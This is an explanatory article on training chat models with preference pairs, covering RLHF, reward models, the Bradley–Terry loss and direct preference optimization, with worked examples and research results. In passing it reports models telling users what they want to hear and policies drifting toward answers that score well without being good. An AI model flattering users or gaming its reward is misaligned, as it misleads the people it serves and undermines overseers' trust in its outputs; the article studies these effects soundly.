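# Can Training on Contrasting Pairs Reach the Frontier, and Why Have Chat Models Not Become General Intelligence?

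## How a chat model is trained, and the two questions about it

A chat model, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, is a language model that its developers have trained further to answer users in conversation. Part of that further training usually uses contrasting pairs, each consisting of two texts with a mark on the one that should score higher. If both texts answer the same prompt and the mark shows which answer is better, the pair is a preference pair. The language-model researcher Nathan Lambert gives an example in *Lecture 1* of his course on the subject, with a prompt that asks, in a single sentence, why the sky is blue. The chosen answer names Rayleigh scattering and explains that air molecules scatter blue light more than longer wavelengths. The rejected answer mentions light, the atmosphere "and stuff". The mark may come from a person, another model or a fixed rule.

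Training on such pairs raises two questions. The first is whether it can make a model as capable as the strongest current models, and how much of those models' ability comes from it. The second is broader. Chat models are better than people at conversation in some respects, yet many observers deny that they are generally intelligent. If those observers are right, what explains the gap?

### From predicting text to answering a question

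A language model takes a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. It writes text one token at a time, adding each chosen token to the sequence before predicting the next. In pre-training, which produces a base model, developers feed the model web pages, books and computer code, and adjust its parameters (the numbers, often billions of them, that determine its output) to make the actual next token more probable. Lambert says pre-training commonly uses 5 to 50 trillion tokens, or more.

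A base model continues text, and the continuation may not be an answer. In *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), OpenAI attributed this partly to the training objective, since predicting the next word of internet text is a different task from doing what a user wants. One example was the prompt "Explain the moon landing to a 6 year old in a few sentences." GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 base model, produced more prompts of the same kind, about gravity, relativity, the big bang and evolution, which could plausibly follow such a line on a web page. InstructGPT, which OpenAI made by training GPT-3 further, began to tell the story of people going to the moon.

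Invented answers to the same prompt illustrate what happens in between. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used this procedure to make InstructGPT, as described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*.

The next stage is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example answers. A labeler, one of about 40 contractors hired by OpenAI, writes a good reply to the moon prompt, explaining that some astronauts flew there in a rocket, walked about and came home. Training then raises the probability of that reply token by token, much as in pre-training, but on a small, carefully made dataset. Ouyang and colleagues used about 13,000 prompts. The model now replies to the request instead of listing similar ones. But it has seen only one acceptable reply per prompt, with nothing to indicate which other replies would be better or worse.

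To collect comparisons, developers have the fine-tuned model write several answers to the moon prompt, and a labeler ranks them. One answer might be plain and correct, another correct but full of details about lunar modules and orbital rendezvous, and a third muddled. Ouyang and colleagues had labelers rank between four and nine answers at a time. Since K answers contain K(K−1)/2 pairs, each ranking yielded between 6 and 36 preference pairs. The team used rankings on about 33,000 prompts to train a reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single score. They fitted the scores to the labelers' choices with the Bradley–Terry model, a formula that turns the difference between two scores into the probability that one answer is preferred.

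The next step is reinforcement learning, which is learning by trial and error from a reward. The model writes a new answer to the moon prompt, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters so that high-scoring answers become more probable. This step needs prompts (about 31,000 for InstructGPT) but no new human labels. Researchers call the model being trained the policy, meaning a probability distribution over answers to a prompt. Suppose that after SFT the policy gives the plain moon answer half the time and the jargon-laden one the other half. After reinforcement learning, it might give the plain one nine times in ten.

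The reward model's number is only a stand-in for what the labelers would have thought, and a policy that pursues it without limit can drift into text that scores well and reads badly. Trainers therefore charge the policy for moving away from its starting point. They measure the movement by the KL divergence:

KL(π ‖ π₀) = the average of log π(y|x) − log π₀(y|x), over answers y drawn from π

Here x is the prompt, π(y|x) is the probability that the policy gives answer y, and π₀(y|x) is the probability that the starting model gives it. If nothing has changed, the divergence is zero. In the moon example, the move from 50–50 to 90–10 gives about 0.37 with natural logarithms. A policy that always gave an answer to which the starting model assigned one chance in a million would reach 13.8. The penalty is thus heaviest, as Lambert notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, his textbook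 on the method, where the policy favors text that the starting model would hardly ever have written. In full, training maximizes the average of

r(x, y) − β [log π(y|x) − log π₀(y|x)]

where r is the reward model's score and β sets the price of drift. The whole sequence goes by the name of reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Many newer recipes add a stage with verifiable rewards, which come from an automatic check such as a matching answer or passing tests.

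### Where learning from comparisons came from

The method is older than chat models, and its first large success was in Atari games and simulated robot control. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) trained programs for these tasks without using the games' scores or any other built-in reward. A person watched two clips of a program's behavior, each one or two seconds long, and picked the better one. A reward model learned from these choices while the program trained to increase the reward that model assigned, and the person kept comparing new clips as the program improved.

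Christiano and colleagues used comparisons because people can often recognize good behavior that they can neither demonstrate nor write down as a formula, and that reason still applies to chat. They taught a simulated robot to do a backflip from about an hour of human feedback, though they saw no clear way to write a reward for one by hand. Across their experiments, people judged less than 1% of the program's interactions with its environment. In some domains, people also found it easier to compare clips than to give one an absolute score.

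Starting in 2019, researchers applied the method to language models, at first for narrow tasks such as summarizing or continuing a text in a given style. Ouyang and colleagues then applied it to the broad mix of requests that OpenAI's customers were sending. Labelers preferred the answers of the largest InstructGPT model 85% of the time over those of GPT-3 at the same size, 175 billion parameters. They still preferred InstructGPT's answers 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples. Later in 2022, OpenAI announced that it had trained ChatGPT by the same methods, with slight differences in how it collected the data.

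### What "frontier performance" can mean

A claim that some method reaches the frontier needs a yardstick, and there are at least three in use.

The most demanding meaning of "reaching the frontier" is equaling the best model of any size or cost. The usual evidence is a set of benchmarks, which are fixed collections of tasks with a rule for scoring the results. A weaker claim is to be the best at a given size, so that a model with 8 billion parameters competes only with others of roughly 8 billion. This matters to anyone who has to run a model on modest hardware, but the best model of its size can still be far behind the best overall. The remaining measure is users' votes. On Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, people compare answers from anonymous models side by side, and their votes produce a ranking. The RLHF Book (the short name for Lambert's textbook) warns that a few thousand examples of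 instruction tuning can substantially raise a model's standing on Arena and similar chat evaluations, and that the gains do not always carry over to harder capabilities.

InstructGPT shows how much the choice of measure matters. After training on human feedback, its smallest version, with 1.3 billion parameters, gave answers that labelers preferred to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. The labelers were paid contractors rather than ordinary users, which is a further reason for care. On TruthfulQA, a benchmark that tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, Ouyang and colleagues found that the same small model did slightly worse than a GPT-3 of its own size, although the larger InstructGPT models did improve on that test.

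Reinforcement learning on the reward model alone also lowered performance on several public benchmarks, including tests of reading comprehension and French-to-English translation. Ouyang and colleagues recovered most of the loss by mixing ordinary pre-training text into the reinforcement learning. The labelers' preferences stayed about the same, so their votes alone would not have shown the loss or the recovery.

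### Enough by themselves, or a useful stage

People who argue about preference training often confuse the claim that pairs alone are enough to reach the frontier with the claim that training on pairs is one useful stage among several. Evidence that this training is useful is easy to find, but very little of it is relevant to whether pairs alone are enough.

Comparing models trained with and without the stage shows how useful it is. Ouyang and colleagues did this and found that in about 73% of cases, labelers preferred InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter model that had stopped after SFT. That is a large gain by the labelers' standard, and most of it came from the pairs, through the reward model. But the policy started from the SFT model, which in turn started from GPT-3, so the experiment doesn't show what the pairs would have done without that earlier training.

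The claim that pairs are sufficient has stronger and weaker versions. Taken literally, "pairs alone" means no pre-training on ordinary text. A weaker version allows a pre-trained base model and removes only the other later stages, SFT and verifiable rewards. It also matters who marks the pairs and who writes the answers in them. If a much stronger model does either job, some of the trained model's ability may have come from that model rather than from the pair format.

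The sources reviewed here offer little support for the literal version. OpenAI estimated that the InstructGPT procedure used less than 2% of the compute and data of pre-training, and suggested that it "unlocks" abilities that GPT-3 already had but that were hard to bring out with prompts alone. An example in The RLHF Book fits this reading. Given the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the base model Llama 3.1 405B and the chat model Tülu 3 405B both supply the right name. The base model then runs on into stray facts about other politicians, gambling law and the calendar, while the chat model adds his dates in office and stops. Lambert concludes that RLHF needs a strong starting point and cannot solve every problem alone, and in his lecture he adds that SFT is still necessary for the best results.

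Training after pre-training does more than polish a model. The Allen Institute for AI released two versions of its small model OLMoE Instruct that differed only in their later training, and the average score over a set of popular benchmarks rose from 35 to 48. That gain comes from the later training as a whole, so it doesn't show how much the preference pairs contributed. Lambert himself now thinks the idea that later training draws out what is already in the model fits light recipes better than the compute-heavy ones behind frontier models. But much of the added compute goes into verifiable rewards, and evidence for those doesn't support preference pairs.

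### The question about general intelligence

The wider dispute starts from the claim that chat models are superhuman in at least some aspects of conversation and that they lack general intelligence, but neither part of this claim is settled.

The clearest reason to call chat models superhuman conversationalists is their breadth and speed. No person can reply within seconds, at any hour, on tax law, organic chemistry and Portuguese grammar. Whether that is enough depends on what else counts, such as being right, noticing that a question rests on a mistake, or remembering what the other person cared about last month. Whether chat models have general intelligence depends on the definition. The term roughly means broad ability across tasks, including new ones, but exact definitions differ, and the same model may satisfy one and fail another. Any explanation of why chat models fall short assumes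 that they do, which is disputed.

The two questions are connected because preference training makes answers more probable when judges approve of them, and chat ability is often measured by asking judges which answer they approve of. Training and measurement have been similar from the beginning. Christiano and colleagues compared their learned rewards to the Elo ratings of chess players, in which the gap between two ratings predicts who will win, and a ranking built from users' votes treats models in much the same way. In the InstructGPT work, training and measurement overlapped almost completely, since the main measure of success was the preference of labelers, some of whom had also produced the training data. Ouyang and colleagues also tested the model with labelers who had taken no part in training, who preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate. This suggests that the model had not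 merely learned the tastes of a few individuals, although it was still graded on the quality it was trained to produce, which was judges' approval.

Approval is some evidence of quality, because judges tend to favor correct answers when they can tell which ones are correct. On tasks where the answer should draw only on a supplied text, InstructGPT made things up about half as often as GPT-3 (21% against 41%). When judges can't tell, the answers they approve of may not be the better ones. Lambert lists the familiar results: answers grow longer than they need to be, and models tell users what they want to hear. A judge comparing two replies to one prompt also learns almost nothing about whether a model could learn an unfamiliar job over a month or carry a project through setbacks, which are among the abilities people have in mind when they doubt that chat models are generally intelligent.

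## What a reward model learns from a pair of answers

In RLHF, the judges' approval reaches the policy through the reward model, which learns only from their choices between answers. To turn those choices into scores, trainers use the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that every answer has a hidden strength p, and that answer 1 beats answer 2 with probability p₁/(p₁ + p₂). Strengths have to be positive, so Lambert, like most of the field, writes each one as exp(r), where the score r can be any number. Dividing top and bottom by exp(r₁) then gives

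P(answer 1 wins) = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r₁ − r₂))) = σ(r₁ − r₂)

where σ, the logistic function, turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Training looks for the parameters that make the judges' actual choices as probable as possible. That is the same as minimizing, on average over all pairs,

loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

Suppose the reward model gives the plain moon answer a score of 2.0 and the jargon-laden one 1.0. The model's probability that a labeler picks the plain answer is then σ(2.0 − 1.0) = 0.731. The loss is −log 0.731 = 0.313 if the labeler picked the plain answer and −log 0.269 = 1.313 if the labeler picked the other. The slope of the loss is also steeper in the second case (0.731 against 0.269), so at this score difference, a wrongly ranked pair pushes the two scores about 2.7 times as hard as a correctly ranked one.

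Scores of 102 and 101 would give the same probability and the same loss. The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, and both answers in a pair belong to one prompt, so adding the same amount to every score for that prompt changes nothing. A score of 5 for a moon answer and 3 for a tax answer therefore does not show that the moon answer is better, and the winner of a pair may be the less bad of two bad answers. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical text on deep learning, describes the procedure as logistic regression on reward differences and warns against reading the raw score as an absolute measure of value. The missing zero point does no harm in reinforcement learning, because the policy chooses among answers to the same prompt, but it matters to anyone who wants a threshold above which an answer is good enough to use.

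### Where the scores come from

The usual reward model is a language model with a different output. A small added layer reads the model's internal representation at the end of the answer and returns one number instead of probabilities for the next token. An answer in a preference dataset typically appears in a single comparison. *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2025) contrasts this with Arena, where 130 chat models had met in more than 1.7 million comparisons, over 26,000 per model. With one comparison per answer, N answers come with only N/2 comparisons, while estimating a separate score for each answer would take at least on the order of N log N. The reward model therefore has to infer the score from features that an answer shares with many others, and it has those features from its earlier training as a language model.

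In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) trained reward models from several starting models on the same preference data. In mathematics, those that began as the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 Instruct, which was already strong in the subject, beat reward models ten times their size that began as Llama models. So even though a reward model learns directly from pairs, it gets some of its judgment from the earlier training of the model it started from.

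The choice of pairs matters too. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) kept one language model frozen and trained only the scoring layer, separately on 10,000 pairs from each of four public datasets. All four versions were then tested on answers from one of those datasets, UltraFeedback. Accuracy depended on how widely the learned scores separated the answers and on how well the training comparisons connected to the test answers. The version trained on UltraFeedback was the most accurate, as expected, since its training pairs and the test answers came from the same dataset.

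Sun and colleagues also question whether the Bradley–Terry formula is needed. To pick the best of several answers, a reward model only has to put them in the right order, and an ordinary classifier trained to tell winners from losers can do that too. Reinforcement learning needs somewhat more than the right order because it weighs the score against a penalty for drift, so the size of the gap between two scores affects how far the policy will move to get the higher one.

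### Who marks the winner

Human labels are expensive, and annotators disagree more than a single label shows. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025) at Nvidia had three to five annotators compare most pairs, using six options from "much better" to "slightly better" in each direction. Their raw agreement was 0.489, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. The team then kept the three most similar judgments for each pair and discarded pairs where those three still differed widely or where their average rounded to zero. Agreement rose to 0.878, and 7,118 pairs remained.

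Another model can judge the answers instead. For *RMB*, a benchmark for reward models, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 Turbo grade answers on a five-point scale and built pairs from the grades. On a sample of 200 pairs, human annotators agreed with the resulting labels about 75% of the time for helpfulness and 78% for harmlessness.

A third source needs no judge. In *RLCD*, Yang, Klein and colleagues (2023) had a base model write one answer under an instruction to be harmless and another under an instruction to be harmful, then marked the first as chosen without anyone reading either. They reasoned that two answers written under the same instruction are often about equally good, so an AI judge's choice between them is mostly noise. In their example, a user wanted to spread a damaging claim about someone. Two answers written under the same instruction both went along with it, yet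 the judge model rated one better, with a probability of 0.577. The opposed instructions produced one answer that advised against the idea and one that encouraged it.

Opposed instructions helped most when the available judge was weak. When a 7-billion-parameter model supplied the pairs, human raters gave the policy trained with opposed instructions an average of 5.62 for harmlessness, against 3.38 for the one trained with AI-judged pairs. With a 30-billion-parameter model, the averages were 4.71 and 4.29, and the two methods tied on helpfulness for the same prompts.

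### Cases that strain a single score

Three labelers can each rank three answers consistently and still form a cycle as a group. If their rankings are A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B, then two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. No set of scores can reproduce these majorities because, as *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) points out, if A scores above B and B above C, then A must score above C. The best Bradley–Terry fit gives all three answers the same score and predicts an even chance for every pair. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) replaces the score with a list of numbers for each answer and a comparison rule that can represent such cycles. This method captured cyclic preferences better than Bradley–Terry models did, but the datasets were made to contain them, so the result doesn't show how often cycles occur among real judges.

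Ties are more common, and trainers often don't let annotators mark them. The Nvidia team offered no "equally good" option because it wanted annotators to look harder at small differences. If many people label a tied pair, their choices cancel out and the fitted gap is near zero. With only one forced label per pair, nothing cancels out, and training pushes two equally good answers apart because the loss keeps falling as the gap widens. RewardBench 2 tests how reward models handle ties with questions that have several right answers, such as a request to name a color of the rainbow. A reward model does well if it puts every right answer above every wrong one and the gap between right and wrong is wider than the spread among the right answers.

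Disagreement between judges can produce the same reward gap as uncertainty within each judge. If 70% of people prefer answer 1, the Bradley–Terry gap is log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. The gap is the same whether everyone slightly prefers answer 1 and sometimes picks answer 2 by mistake, or 70% firmly prefer answer 1 and 30% firmly prefer answer 2. Cleaning the data, as the Nvidia team did, makes labels more reliable but also removes many of the pairs on which people really differ.

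Two good answers may also differ only in style. The Nvidia annotators still consistently preferred one answer in 45.5% of pairs with identical helpfulness ratings. Some of those preferences will reflect real differences in quality too small for a five-point scale, and others will reflect a taste for stylistic features such as bullet points. A benchmark called RM-Bench tests how well reward models resist style and notice small differences in content. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) reports that four older scalar models score between 90 and 95 on the original RewardBench but only between 68 and 72 on RM-Bench. A newer model, Skywork-Reward-V2 with 8 billion parameters, reaches 82.6 on RM-Bench, so the weakness is smaller but remains.

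The most damaging case is a longer answer that is wrong. If the judge misses the error and rewards thoroughness, the wrong answer becomes the chosen one, and the loss does not distinguish this label from a correct one. Even with correct labels, the reward model may fail to spot the error. On *Long-form RewardBench* (2026), most scalar models were only about 70% accurate in mathematical reasoning, although they led the overall ranking.

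### Adding the reason back

In all of these cases the pair records which answer won but not why. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who froze during a presentation. One answer sympathizes and offers a short bulleted list of advice, while the other explains the amygdala and recommends practice. The first should win because it is kind, but a reward model that prefers it for its bullets also matches the label. Over many pairs the model may learn the true reason, but only if the dataset contains enough kind answers that win without bullets.

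One response is to record more than which answer was preferred. The Nvidia team had both ratings and preferences for the same answers, and compared ways of using them with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Training on plain pairs scored 91.5 on RewardBench. The score rose to 92.7 when the team multiplied each pair's loss by the strength of the preference, so that "much better" counted three times as much as "slightly better". Training on helpfulness ratings alone gave 93.0, and training on the ratings first and then on the weighted pairs gave 93.7. The gains are real but small, and the test left little room for larger ones.

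The annotators had also written down their reasons. A model trained to imitate these justifications before giving its verdict scored 88.1, lower than the 90.0 from the same setup with only the verdict.

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) instead changes the model's output to a probability for each grade on a fixed scale. The chance that one answer beats another is the chance that its grade is higher. If judges disagree about an answer, its probabilities can peak near both the top and the bottom of the scale. Labels of "good", "normal" or "bad" tie the grades to absolute quality, which pairs cannot do. On four benchmarks, the 32-billion-parameter version averaged 74.2, against 71.3 for GPT-4o as a judge. Adding the quality labels changed the averages by less than a point in either direction, so the labels are useful mainly for giving scores an absolute meaning,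 not for improving the ranking.

Much recent work is on generative reward models, which write out an assessment before they judge. *RightDiff* (2026) distinguishes them from scalar models and from off-the-shelf chat models prompted to compare answers. Trainers commonly use reinforcement learning here too, rewarding the model when its verdict matches the label. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that this works less well than it does for mathematics. A wrong derivation seldom produces the right number, whereas a bad critique has an even chance of picking the right one of two answers. The team, at Alibaba, compared the models' critiques with human ones and judged the critique flawed in 26% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct verdicts and 34% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's. The exact percentages are somewhat uncertain, because the team used Gemini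 2.5 Pro to make the comparisons and had checked its methods on only 49 hand-labeled examples.

Lai and colleagues found that rewarding verdicts alone can make this worse. Before training, Qwen3-14B gave a reason that didn't match the reference in 40.0% of its correct verdicts on a set of human preferences. Training on verdicts alone raised that share to 46.9%. When the reward also required a matching reason, the share fell to 29.2%, and accuracy rose slightly, from 75.5% to 76.3%. Researchers at Alibaba also improved accuracy by adding a bonus for critiques that shared their main points with human ones. But rewarding reasons can't replace rewarding verdicts. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) reports that a model rewarded only for its reasoning began to give verdicts that contradicted that reasoning.

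To use a written comparison in reinforcement learning, it must be turned back into a number. Generative models rank answers better than they grade them, so *RRC* (2026) has them rank the answers and computes the reward from the ranking. The resulting rewards were more reliable on six benchmarks.

These repairs work up to a point, but the added information comes from outside the pair. People supplied the ratings and critiques, and Gemini 3 Pro wrote the reference reasons in Lai and colleagues' training data. The results of a policy trained with such a reward model are therefore not evidence of what pairs alone can teach.

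### Whether accuracy on pairs predicts a better policy

Researchers usually test a reward model on pairs that it has not seen, counting how often it scores the chosen answer higher. As leading models passed 90% on RewardBench, Malik and colleagues built its successor from 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them unpublished questions from real users. In most of the test the reward model must find the one right answer among four, so guessing yields 25%. The best model in the team's ranking, from the Skywork-Reward-V2 family, averaged 84.1, but managed only 66.3 on precise instructions such as answering without the letter u. (Lai and colleagues report scores above 90 on the same benchmark, but for two answers at a time.)

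RMB covers 49 kinds of request and likewise finds that picking the best answer from a list is harder than picking the better of two. GPT-4o, which ranked first, picked the more helpful of two answers 81.5% of the time and the best of a longer list 63.9% of the time. GPT-4 Turbo had graded the answers, so GPT-4o may have ranked first partly because the two models judge answers similarly.

A reward model's benchmark score is useful if it helps predict the model's effect in practice. The simplest use of a reward model is best-of-N sampling, in which a policy writes N answers and the reward model picks one. Malik and colleagues tested 113 reward models on sets of 16 answers and found a correlation of 0.87 between the RewardBench 2 score and the quality of the picks. In counseling dialogues, *PRMB* (2026) found a weaker correlation of 0.633, which was only marginally significant.

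Best-of-N closely resembles the benchmark test, since both involve choosing from a fixed list. Benchmark scores are much less closely tied to results in reinforcement learning, where the policy changes as it trains and may drift toward answers that score well without being good, which researchers call overoptimization. When Malik and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter policy with 17 different reward models, those with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 brought it to about 60 on a set of nine tasks. Direct preference optimization had reached the same level without a separate reward model. Some reward models with higher scores did worse, because they were built from a different model than the policy was or had learned from different prompts.

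Lai and colleagues found a starker case when they trained the same 8-billion-parameter policy under two generative reward models with nearly equal accuracy, 87.9% and 88.5% on pairs from RewardBench 2. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but the policy kept improving under the first model and collapsed in performance under the second. The second model had given a reason that didn't match the reference in 36.7% of its correct verdicts, compared with 20.1% for the first. Two reward models are too few to establish a general rule, but they show that models with nearly equal accuracy can produce very different policies.

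In a broader test, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, trained four small policies with 13 reward models each. The correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the policy's improvement stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. They used another reward model's score as the measure of true quality, but saw similar trends with a GPT model as judge.

They also offer an explanation. Suppose the best answer deserves a reward of 1, a mediocre one 0.8 and all others −1, and that the policy writes the mediocre answer far more often than the best. Reinforcement learning strengthens what the policy already tends to write, so the policy shifts toward the mediocre answer first and can stay there for a very long time. A reward model that wrongly gives the mediocre answer −1 leads the policy straight to the best one. Other errors, such as those on answers the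 policy almost never writes, make little difference. Accuracy counts all these errors equally, without taking the policy into account. An adjusted measure that doesn't penalize some of the harmless errors usually predicted improvement better, but still weakly.

*From Coarse to Fine* (2026), however, found that on writing tasks its benchmark ranked reward models in the same order as the policies trained with them, though it compared only a few. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests whether reward models can follow individual users' tastes, also reports that its scores match the performance of trained policies more closely than other benchmarks' scores do. Both benchmarks use tasks close to the one the policy is trained for, and the mismatches Malik and colleagues found suggest that this closeness matters. They recommend using the recipe of a high-scoring reward model to train a new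 one suited to the policy, rather than using the top-scoring model as it is.

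## A separate reward model or direct training on the pairs

In direct preference optimization (DPO), the policy learns from the pairs directly, so trainers don't have to match a reward model to it. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced the method, reported that with almost no tuning it equaled or beat reinforcement learning on a reward model. DPO also takes less compute, because the policy trains on existing answers instead of writing new ones as it learns. The paper left open whether a policy trained this way handles unfamiliar inputs as well as one trained on an explicit reward.

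### Two routes from one objective

Both methods aim to maximize the RLHF objective, the average reward minus the penalty for drift. With E for the average over the policy's answers, it reads:

J(π) = E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π₀)

The policy that maximizes J has an exact formula:

π*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The formula multiplies each answer's starting probability by a factor that grows with its reward. Z(x) is the sum of π₀(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) over all possible answers, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. Suppose the plain moon answer has a reward of 2.0 and the jargon-laden one 1.0, and the starting model gives each half the time. The best policy then gives the plain answer 73% of the time with β = 1 and more than 99.99% of the time with β = 0.1.

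To check the formula, take logarithms and solve for the reward:

r(x, y) = β log [π*(y|x)/π₀(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

Substituting this into J gives J(π) = β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π*). The first term doesn't depend on the policy. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two policies are identical, so J is highest when π equals π*.

Nobody can compute Z(x) for a language model, because the sum runs over every possible text. Reinforcement learning therefore approaches π* by trial and error. DPO instead reads the equation for the reward in the other direction. Any policy π is the best policy for some reward, which the equation supplies once π takes the place of π*. The term β log Z(x) is the same for both answers in a pair, so, as *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) also shows, it drops out of the reward difference in the Bradley–Terry loss. With y_c for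 the chosen answer and y_r for the rejected one, the loss becomes

loss = −log σ(β log [π(y_c|x)/π₀(y_c|x)] − β log [π(y_r|x)/π₀(y_r|x)])

The policy and the starting model can supply all four probabilities, so trainers can minimize this loss much as they would in supervised training.

### When the chosen answer becomes less likely

Suppose β is 0.1 and training has raised the log-probability of the plain moon answer by 2 and lowered that of the jargon-laden one by 1. The margin is 0.1 × (2 − (−1)) = 0.3, and the loss is −log σ(0.3) = 0.554, down from 0.693 before training, when both changes were zero. If the two log-probabilities had instead fallen by 1 and 4, the margin would be 0.1 × (−1 − (−4)) = 0.3 again, and the loss would be the same. But the plain answer is 7.4 times as likely as before training in the first case, and has only 37% of its original probability in the second. Since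 the probabilities of all answers add up to one, the probability that both answers lose in the second case goes to answers outside the pair.

In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) use the term "likelihood displacement" for the fall in the chosen answer's probability during training. Earlier work had attributed it to factors such as long answers or many training examples, but Razin and colleagues trained small models on one prompt at a time, with single-word answers, and the probability still fell. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, averaged over ten runs, and the opposite answer, "Yes", was among the words that gained most. The effect can also be harmless. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but much of the gain went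 to variants such as a lowercase "yes".

The cause is how the model represents words. Each word has a vector, and a training step moves the model's internal state in the direction of the chosen word's vector minus the rejected word's. If "No" and "Never" have similar vectors, the subtraction cancels most of what they share, and the remainder may point toward "Yes". The same can happen with longer answers that have similar internal representations. Razin and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on pairs meant to make it refuse unsafe requests, and its refusal rate on a safety benchmark dropped from 74.4% to 33.4%. Removing the pairs whose two answers were most similar prevented the drop, and worked better than adding a term that rewards imitating the chosen answer.

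Reinforcement learning has a safeguard here that DPO on fixed pairs lacks. If the policy begins to answer "Yes", the reward model scores that answer, and a low score makes it less likely. This helps only if the reward model scores the new answer correctly.

### Why a detour through a reward model might help

The benefit of a separate reward model is still puzzling, because both routes learn from the same pairs. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) points out that training a reward model can only lose information from the pairs. Answers that the policy writes and the reward model scores add no new human judgments. Swamy and colleagues also prove that the two routes lead to the same policy if the optimization is exact and the reward model and the policy can represent the same set of rewards. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*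 (2026) gives a related result for DPO with continually collected comparisons. That paper also assumes exact optimization and does not claim that practical implementations coincide.

One proposed explanation is coverage, or how many of the answers the policy can reach appear in the pairs. Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, give a minimal case with three possible answers. The starting model gives the first two answers half the time each and never gives the third, and in the only pair, the first is preferred to the second. DPO's loss reaches its minimum whenever the second answer has zero probability, even if the policy gives the first 10% of the time and the third 90%. The exact solution of the reinforcement learning objective rules this out, because an answer that starts at zero probability stays there. Real language models give every text at least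 a tiny probability, so this protection is weaker in practice. In a small simulation where no probability was zero, DPO still raised the probability of an answer missing from the pairs from 0.11 to 0.23. The learned reward model also overrated some missing answers, but the KL penalty limited the effect.

Swamy and colleagues accept that coverage contributes to the gap but doubt that it fully explains it. They cite earlier experiments in which adding an explicit KL penalty to DPO narrowed the gap without closing it.

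Another possible explanation is that reinforcement learning uses fresh samples. Fixed pairs contain answers that an earlier model wrote, while reinforcement learning scores the current policy's answers, including its latest mistakes. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) describes DPO as gaining simplicity and stability but giving up exploration by the current policy. However, the reward model that scores the fresh answers was itself trained on the old pairs. When Swamy and colleagues nearly tripled the number of training examples by adding prompts, the policy hardly improved, which suggests that extra samples are not valuable in themselves.

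Their own explanation is that judging is often easier than producing. In a maze, for example, judging a finished path only requires checking that it reaches the exit without crossing a wall, whereas finding a path requires knowing which way to turn at every junction. Similarly, a reward model scores a finished answer, while DPO builds its score from the probability of each successive word, which is harder to learn. On this account, a reward model can learn a fairly simple rule from a limited number of pairs, and reinforcement learning then searches only among policies that do well by that rule, while DPO has to use the same pairs to search among all policies.

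To test this, they trained small language models to write summaries, using either ordinary DPO or online DPO, and tried to make the policy's training data the only difference. In online DPO, the policy wrote 25 summaries per prompt during training, a reward model ranked them, and the best and worst became a new pair for the ordinary DPO loss. The reward model began from the same fine-tuned model as the policy and was trained on the same original pairs as ordinary DPO. With GPT-4o as judge, online DPO had a win rate 10 to 12 points higher than ordinary DPO. It also improved a policy already trained with ordinary DPO, without any new human labels.

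If this advantage exists because judging is easier than producing, it should disappear on tasks where the two are equally hard. For two-word summaries, online DPO gained only about one point. It gained nothing when Swamy and colleagues replaced the judge with ROUGE-L, which counts how many words of a human-written reference summary reappear in order. A model can't judge by that standard without knowing the reference, and if it knows the reference, it can simply write it out. For full-length summaries, a reward model much smaller than the policy picked the best of several about as well as one of the policy's own size, which also supports the explanation.

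These are the most direct tests of the idea so far, but they cover only one kind of task and use small models. A two-word summary also gives any method less room to outperform the others. If the explanation is right, the gap should vanish with enough comparisons, but it stayed about the same as the researchers used more of the dataset. They take this to mean that even the full dataset is far too small. That may be right, but the prediction remains untested.

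### Comparisons of the two routes

Most early comparisons used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how much the policy changes in each update. Xu and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on 170,000 ranked pairs of assistant answers. With GPT-4 as the judge, the PPO model's answers won 42% of the time and the DPO model's won 30%, with the rest tied. They also tried iterated DPO, in which the latest policy writes new answers before each round and a reward model scores them. This narrowed PPO's lead to 36% against 28%.

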